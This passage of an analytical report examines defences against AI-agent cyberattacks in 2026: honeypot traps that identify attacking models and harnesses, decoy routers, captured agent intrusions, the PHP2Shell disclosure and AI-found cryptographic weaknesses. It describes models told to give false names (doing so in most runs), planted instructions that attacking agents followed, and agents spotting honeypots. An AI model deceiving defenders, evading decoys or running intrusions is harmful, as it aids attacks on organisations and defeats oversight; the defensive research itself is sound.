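The last trap in the table identifies the attacker's harness from its behavior, without asking the attacker anything. Harnesses differ in how they shorten passwords before the model reads them, how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. The trap leaks credentials, delays one answer by 150 seconds and records what the harness sends back. The published percentages are consistent with six errors in 72 runs, half of them in very short sessions. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in Claude Code, so the 96% result for that harness may reflect the model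 as well as the harness.

### Models the trap has not seen

After a capability jump, defenders would most like to recognise the newest model, but there is least evidence that they can. Pasquini and colleagues tested accuracy on held-out harnesses and goals, but never on a held-out model. Their writing-style formula always returns a known model, so it would misidentify a new model as the known one with the most similar writing.

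A trap can identify a new model from a declared name, since this requires no template. In a small trial on the real internet, a trap recorded an attack by DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the tests. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and only the trap's evidence indicates which model and harness the attacker used.

Declared names are also the easiest evidence to fake. The researchers told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The 77% is probably optimistic, because identification by style was correct in only 51% to 54% of runs across all 15 models on the same trap.

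The proposed remedy is to believe the name an agent gives only if the defender already has a template for that model, and otherwise to rely on style. This raised accuracy against the lying agents from 8% to 79%. But it would also discard the truthful name of a new model and replace it with a wrong one. It would also believe an agent that falsely names a model that has a template, a case the test didn't cover because all its false names belonged to models without templates. It would be safer to report an unfamiliar name as unconfirmed and have someone investigate.

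Defenders can shorten the wait by adding a template as soon as a model comes out. This takes a few test attacks and no retraining, so D might be only hours. But it works only if the model will carry out the attacks. The researchers left out the most capable closed models because they refused, and could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme. Open-weight models are easier to add, which is useful because no provider can monitor how attackers use them.

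New harnesses are less of a problem. The researchers wrote their rules from the source code of about 20 harnesses, so the trap can sometimes identify a harness the first time it attacks.

Defenders who correctly identify the model behind an attack know whom to ask for help, though this doesn't stop the attack. If the model is closed, its provider can search its logs for the same attack. If it is open-weight, defenders could use repeated sightings to work out when attackers began using it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took at least seven weeks to announce the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. A network of decoys might have shown sooner when the rise began.

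### Sending the attacker to a copy

A decoy can also protect a real system directly. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code and plan decoy pages, fake credentials and other lures. A router flags a visitor as an attacker if they use a fake credential, open a decoy page or attack a part of the application that Claude had marked as a likely target. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

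The researchers tried this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against Artex, an attack tool that ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash. US officials later suspected that Artex was used in the breaches of federal agencies.

| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without decoys | Compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| Artex | The same 40 | 20 | 0 in 31 valid runs |
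| Artex | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The router typically identified Artex after five or six requests, in under half a minute. In 26 of the 51 valid runs, Artex's exploits succeeded against the decoy copy while the real application stayed intact. A defender who recorded the requests from those runs would have a working exploit and could use it to write a detection rule for everyone else.

Decoys are one of the few defences that could be ready before an unknown flaw is discovered. Nobody told the defending model which flaw each application had, and 17 of its 39 plans for the first set of applications failed to mark the vulnerable part as a likely target. But Artex probed so widely that it usually hit another lure first. Planning cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. All of it was done before the attack, so G in the formula can be zero.

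The researchers ran each application only once per configuration, and seeing no successes in so few runs doesn't rule out an occasional one. For the applications that Artex had compromised without decoys, the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 11.6%. The researchers also did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well. A simple link-following program, used to simulate an innocent visitor, never ended up on the copy in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload files as real customers do. A customer whom the router sent to the copy by mistake would stay there.

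### What decoys caught in 2026

On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a program for writing and sharing Python code. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the intrusion and considers it the first by an AI agent that it has captured. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives the timeline in UTC:

- At 18:23 the attacker exploited a known flaw in marimo and began collecting credentials within 30 seconds.
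- At 19:26 the attacker used one of the stolen keys to enter an Amazon cloud account and found another key there.
- Between 19:30 and 19:32 the attacker used that key to log in to another server and copied out a database.

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span almost 69 minutes. The last stage, where Clark thinks the agent's involvement was clearest, took 113 seconds.

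Clark doesn't say whether the target was a decoy, but it probably was. Sysdig had set up honeypots running marimo on several cloud services within hours of the flaw's disclosure in April, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that earlier attacks through the same flaw hit honeypots. If the target was a customer's server, the case is much less reassuring, because the attacker stole the database.

Four traits persuaded Clark that an agent was composing the commands as it went:

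- It guessed which tables an unidentified database would contain, including one that didn't fit the application the other tables suggested.
- A planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands marked off and shortened their output in ways that help a program read it.
- The attacker took passwords and names from the results of one command and used them in the next.

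None of these is conclusive alone, as Clark partly concedes, and a person pasting commands from a chatbot could produce most of them. Sysdig argues that such a person would leave visible pauses. Clark describes the pace as "sub-second", but the published commands in the final stage are 8 to 22 seconds apart, so Reworr and Volkov's timing test might have classed this attacker as human.

The traits are also more useful in a decoy than on a company's own network. Employees now use AI agents that run commands with output formatted for a program to read, so a rule that flagged such commands everywhere would cause the false alarms that decoys avoid.

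The attacker also sent 12 requests to the cloud service from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. That would be a serious problem for Roh and colleagues' router if it recognised visitors by address, because it would treat each new address as a new visitor. In their experiments, the attacker's requests all came through one known channel.

A second marimo attack, on 29 May, provided stronger evidence. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker's software followed an instruction planted in the target's error message and also repeated an instruction that would have been invisible to a person. A crude script that requests every address it finds might follow the planted instruction, but it is unlikely to do both. So Palisade's method was still catching some agents 19 months after its publication.

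Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of decoys that imitate AI services. Some attackers take over exposed AI servers and use them to run their own agents against other organisations. A decoy that imitates such a server could therefore capture an attacker's instructions, as Anthropic's logs did, even if the attacker avoids commercial providers.

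Decoy servers also caught attacks on a new PHP flaw in October. For most honeypots, though, nobody knows how many of the recorded attackers were AI agents. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommended in May that existing honeypot operators start recording agents' activity, and that governments pay for research on decoys designed for agents.

### Agents that recognise decoys

Developers train newer models to resist planted instructions, because criminals use the same trick against ordinary users' AI assistants. Pasquini and colleagues compared such an instruction with their own trap on five models. The trap obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instruction obtained it in none of 30. Every model recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of 21 runs the agent then called the server a honeypot or a trap.

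The instruction still partly worked, because the agents sent 27 messages to the address it named, though with false names or no content. Such messages would show that an AI agent was there, which is all Palisade's honeypot was meant to detect, but they would not identify the model.

Agents can also recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19% without them. An attacker who knows what to look for can therefore avoid many standard decoys. A decoy that thousands of people install unchanged is easy to describe, just as malware that is reused unchanged is easy to detect by its signature.

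Pasquini and colleagues accept that a decoy loses value once attackers know about it, so they automated making new ones. One AI agent designs a trap and others attack it. The software then prompts the attackers to report any suspicions and revises the design. No agent treated the request for its model's name as hostile during an attack, although two of nine mentioned it when asked afterwards. But attackers can improve the clues they use to spot decoys just as easily, and nobody has yet measured which side improves faster.

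An AI attacker that recognises one decoy may still fall for another. In five of Roh and colleagues' runs, Artex labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine. Touching a single lure is enough to trigger their router. An agent that becomes too suspicious may also skip real systems, which spares them an attack.

Some designers want decoys to disrupt attackers as well as observe them. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), the security company Tracebit used 773 simulated attacks by seven models to test nine kinds of trap that waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets. David reports in *ARTEX Honeypots* (2026) that others have built laboratory decoys that run code inside the attacker's software, but Pasquini and colleagues regard this as a form of hacking back and unsuitable for general use.

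### Broad campaigns and chosen victims

A decoy on the public internet sees only attackers who happen to choose it. If m of the N systems that look vulnerable are decoys, and an attacker tries k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

If 100 of 100,000 systems are decoys, an attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of hitting at least one. An attacker who tries 30, about as many as GTG-1002 targeted, has a 3% chance. The chance is even lower for a group that picks its victims by name, because it has no reason to visit an unknown server. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge this limitation and add that attackers may save their more sophisticated methods for specific targets.

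Decoys can give most targets of a broad campaign some warning. If the attacker works through all 100,000 systems in ten days, it first contacts a decoy after about 2.4 hours on average, when it has attacked 1% of the systems. If defenders then need one day to write and install a detection, it will be ready before the attacker reaches the remaining 89%. If the whole campaign takes a single afternoon, it will end before the detection is ready.

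An organisation that fears a targeted attack can put decoys inside its own network, where an intruder may find them regardless of why it targeted that organisation. These include fake credentials that no employee has a reason to use, so using one sets off an alarm. If one in ten of the credentials an intruder finds is fake, trying one carries a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, and trying 20 carries an 88% chance. The persistence that made the Hugging Face agents so hard to follow would also have made them more likely to trigger an alert, and one such alert could have justified waking someone on Saturday night.

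*Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity that supports this placement. AI models often fell for decoys, and their attacks were strongest at breaking in and weaker at later stages. Internal decoys can still cause false alarms, because a company's own inventory software may touch them, but such programs are few and easy to list in advance.

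## Advance notice of flaws found by AI: PHP and cryptography in late 2026

Decoys and internet sensors can warn defenders only after they receive traffic from an attacker. A researcher who finds a flaw first can warn the people who have to fix it before anyone attacks. In late 2026, people using strong AI models gave two such warnings. One was about PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites, and the other was about some of the cryptography that protects the internet. PHP's developers had more than two months' notice, but the first known attempt to exploit the flaw still came before their fix. The cryptographic weaknesses may be harder to defend against, because some attacks on cryptography leave the victim nothing to detect.

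### From a stalled repair to an emergency

A PHP developer found the flaw without AI in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). While fixing another problem, the developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment. PHP's developers suspected that an attacker could use this, but nobody found a way, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

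On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. According to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, the audit used an AI model to show that the flaws could be exploited in practice. Fixing them then became the security team's top priority.

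The name PHP2Shell covers both this flaw and a related one, in which PHP reuses memory left over from an earlier request. The dates below come mainly from the foundation, Amazon's account as quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw to PHP's developers |
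| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot receives the first known exploit attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon's honeypots receive further attempts, probably from several attackers |
| 21 October, 03:02 | The internet company Cloudflare switches on a filter |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22 October | Splunk publishes detections |
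| 26 October | News reports describe successful attacks on a researcher's honeypots |

PHP's developers had 67 days of warning (L) before the first known attempt. If D is the time needed to release a fix, it was 71 days, which leaves a gap (G) of four days. The first public sign came three days after that attempt, so website owners had no advance warning and their L was negative.

The four-day figure is uncertain because Amazon doesn't know whether the attempt would have worked on a real server, and an earlier attempt may have missed its honeypots. Amazon didn't publish the finding until 22 October, so the honeypot gave other defenders no warning before the fix.

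### Why the secret got out

PHP's developers publish source code, but most people install PHP from somewhere else, such as a Linux distribution or a hosting company. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the fix therefore had to go through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others. Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, said the team had also coordinated fixes for versions that PHP no longer supports.

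Each organisation that prepares a fix in advance can also leak it. If 50 organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking, the secret survives only 36% of the time. These numbers are invented, but PHP's plan did fail in this way. Calif mistakenly published a video of its working exploit, which sped up other people's attempts to write one (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation brought the release forward by a day.

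Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early, then published fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, because they show that somebody was already trying to exploit the flaws. But Chainguard's decision mainly protected its own customers, and it let any attacker study the fix while everyone else was still waiting. Dusch says people can turn a fix into an exploit much faster than before.

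Nobody has explained how the attacker of 17 October knew about the flaw. The attacker may have learned of it through a leak or found it independently. Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits all found it, although some of them were working on related audits. If AI makes it likely that several groups will find the same flaw within months, keeping it secret gives defenders less time than it used to.

### Filters and detection rules

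A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and drops those that look like attacks. PHP's team gave Cloudflare and other firewall suppliers advance notice so they could write rules before the release. Cloudflare's rules looked for signs of an attack in both the incoming request and the server's response, so a firewall that missed the attack might still stop stolen data from leaving (Cloudflare, 2026).

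Cloudflare's filter took effect about 11 hours before the fix but at least three days after the first attempt Amazon recorded. EconoTimes reports that Cloudflare activated it after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws. Cloudflare may have had the filter ready earlier and waited to activate it, because attackers can probe a filter to learn what it blocks.

Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that day. Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes. By 22 October, its maker had confirmed no break-ins among the more than five million sites the firewall protects.

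The filters can be credited with the lack of break-ins at protected sites only if similar unprotected sites were broken into, and few attacks seem to have worked on unfiltered servers. A more useful test would be to send many versions of a working exploit through each filter and count how many get past.

Splunk also published detection rules quickly, one day after the disclosure, compared with the 22-day median that Shoaib and colleagues found. The rules flag unusual file uploads, large requests that end in a server error, PHP running out of memory, and suspicious processes on the server afterwards. The rules for suspicious processes could also catch an intruder who got in through a different flaw.

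OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) shows how effective and how fragile such rules can be. Part of the attack is a field that PHP uses to track the progress of an upload. OffSeq's honeypots had not received that field in the previous six weeks, so a rule that detected it would have raised almost no false alarms there. It could raise more on a real website, which may use the field to show visitors a progress bar. The rule would also have missed OffSeq's earliest suspicious requests, which lacked the field and arrived more than 18 hours before the first request that had it, although OffSeq is less sure that these early requests were attacks. One attack tool put its own name in its requests, but a rule that looked for the name would stop working if somebody edited it out.

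Ordinary server logs contain less than OffSeq recorded. They usually list the address, the page requested and the response, but leave out the body of the request, which contains most of this attack. PHP also processes the body before the website's own code runs, so the website may log nothing. Laracraft's *PHP2Shell*, a guide for server owners, warns that an attempt leaves few traces and that installing the fix won't reveal whether someone got in earlier. Amazon advised investigators to search records going back to at least 17 October, which is possible only for organisations that kept them.

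### Emergency or overreaction?

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. Many operators could not act immediately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. An organisation with an up-to-date list of its software could have skipped the first step.

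Five days later, the feared wave of break-ins had not come. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploit requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October. Of those addresses, 171 were sending code to run on the server, not just probing it. Unit 42 had meanwhile withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell.

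The first firm evidence of successful attacks came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. His honeypots recorded 35 cases in which an attacker's request gave control of a command line. He could match each request to the process it started, which is much stronger evidence than a count of attempts. But he had deliberately made the server easy to exploit, with a single worker process handling every request.

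That detail may explain why so little happened elsewhere. The attack depends on reaching the same worker process at the right moment, and on a busy website other visitors' requests get in the way, as the computer scientist Steve Bagley argues in a video Tsai links to. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works under load, with several workers and ordinary settings, so luck and timing limit crude attacks more than skilled ones.

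Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Dream, the company that had reconstructed the attack on Taiwan, counts 25 servers in what is evidently the same campaign. It says the attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control, and that they appeared to be Chinese and to have used AI. Firewalls are hard to protect with web filters, because a company's filter often does not cover the firewall's own pages.

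In December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. The evidence fits a serious flaw that was hard to exploit at scale. Going offline was still a reasonable precaution, because on 21 October nobody outside a few laboratories could have known that the flaw was hard to exploit at scale, and a few hours offline did most organisations less harm than a break-in would have. Nobody can say how many break-ins the filters and rapid patching prevented, because there is no comparable group of websites that did nothing.

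The flaw will also remain useful to attackers for a long time. VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP's developers no longer support. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. Those systems would need a filter permanently. A month after PHP2Shell, Cloudflare (2026) issued another filter to all its customers, including those who pay nothing. This one was for ruby2shell, a flaw that lets attackers corrupt memory in common Ruby web applications without logging in.

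### When exploitation comes before disclosure

Researchers often measure the urgency of patching by the time from disclosure to exploitation:

time to exploitation = date of first exploitation − date of disclosure.

The result is negative when attackers start first. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes a similar case from 2025, in which Amazon's honeypots received attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before its disclosure. The Mandiant average that GreyNoise cites is minus seven days.

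An average like this can mislead. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after disclosure and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is

(9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days,

yet in nine cases out of ten, defenders had five days to act. The median is plus five. A single long-running espionage campaign can therefore move the mean a great deal while changing nothing for most organisations. Flaws that nobody exploits have no date and drop out of the calculation, so the average also can't show how likely exploitation is.

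The definition of exploitation matters just as much. For PHP2Shell, the time is minus four days if an attempt against a honeypot counts, and at most plus five days if the attack must be shown to work. If exploitation means reliable, large-scale attacks on ordinary websites, there was still no date to use as of 26 October.

Most website owners would learn more from how soon attackers start trying every site. For PHP2Shell, that was under an hour. Amazon argues that 7- or 30-day deadlines for fixing critical flaws on internet-facing systems assume a delay that no longer exists, and that organisations should set deadlines in hours. The traffic supports this even though most early attempts probably failed, because an owner can't know in advance whether the first working exploit will take an hour or a month.

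### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

The second warning was much vaguer. On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software update can correct them only by changing the cryptographic method.

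The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods either. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how much warning the government had.

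It is publicly known that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics. The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Official statements differed in tone. The three agencies announced that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Record reported in December that the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned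 algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat either. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that disaster is not imminent.

The two American notices may simply concern different secrets. Suppose information must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. Anything sent just before the switch is exposed if

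x + y > z,

a test known as Mosca's inequality. With y = 1 and z = 3, a password that expires next week is safe, but a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years is not. An attacker can record the cable now and decrypt it later.

### Attacks that leave the victim no record

The companies have not said which uses of cryptography the weaknesses undermine, and the consequences for detection differ greatly from one use to another. Encryption, for example, hides the contents of a message. A digital signature proves that a message, payment or software update came from whoever holds a secret key.

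| Attack | Victim's own records | Other possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting PHP2Shell | Large requests, server errors, new processes | Similar requests to decoys and filters |
| Decrypting intercepted traffic | An ordinary connection | None, unless the attacker uses what they learn |
| Forging a signature on an update | A new program with a valid signature, and its later behaviour | The real publisher never released the file |
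| Forging a login or payment | A login or payment that appears genuine | The owner knows they did not make it |

Decryption is the extreme case because an attacker who copies traffic from a cable and breaks the encryption on their own computers changes nothing on the victim's network. No signature, behavioural rule or anomaly detector on that network can detect this. Decoys might occasionally help, if the attacker read a fake password in the traffic and later used it.

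A forgery at least gives the victim something to examine, but checking the signature won't expose it. Bitcoin payments, for example, rely on signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics. The companies have not said whether that mathematics is affected. If someone could forge those signatures, each theft would appear in Bitcoin's public ledger but look exactly like a payment by the owner.

Without telemetry, detection catches nothing, so c in the earlier formula for missed attacks is zero. The number missed is then r × T, where r is the number of attacks per day and T is the number of days the old cryptography remains in use. This number doesn't depend on the gap G, so writing a detection rule sooner doesn't help. Defenders can reduce only T. Telemetry can still help a little with that, because connection records can show which systems continue to use older algorithms.

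Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves just under seven months, to the end of June 2027. Whether that is soon enough depends on when someone else finds the same weaknesses. The two companies found them within months of each other, and they point out that there are also laboratories outside America. Open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. If that lag applied here, counted from the announcement, others could reach this ability between April and July 2027. That estimate is rough. It could be too late because the discoveries are older than the announcement, or too early because nobody outside the companies has been able to use or copy the models that made them.

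Withholding the details probably makes sense while nearly everyone still depends on the old algorithms. PHP's developers could keep their secret until a fix was almost ready, and it still leaked two days early. Replacing cryptography across the internet will take far longer and involve too many people for the details to stay secret. But secrecy also makes defence harder, because an organisation that uses several older algorithms doesn't know which to replace first and has to trust the companies and officials who do. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so outsiders have reason to wonder whose interests shaped what was disclosed.

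Even a prompt switch to a new encryption method protects only what an organisation sends afterwards, because anything an attacker has already recorded stays encrypted with the old method.
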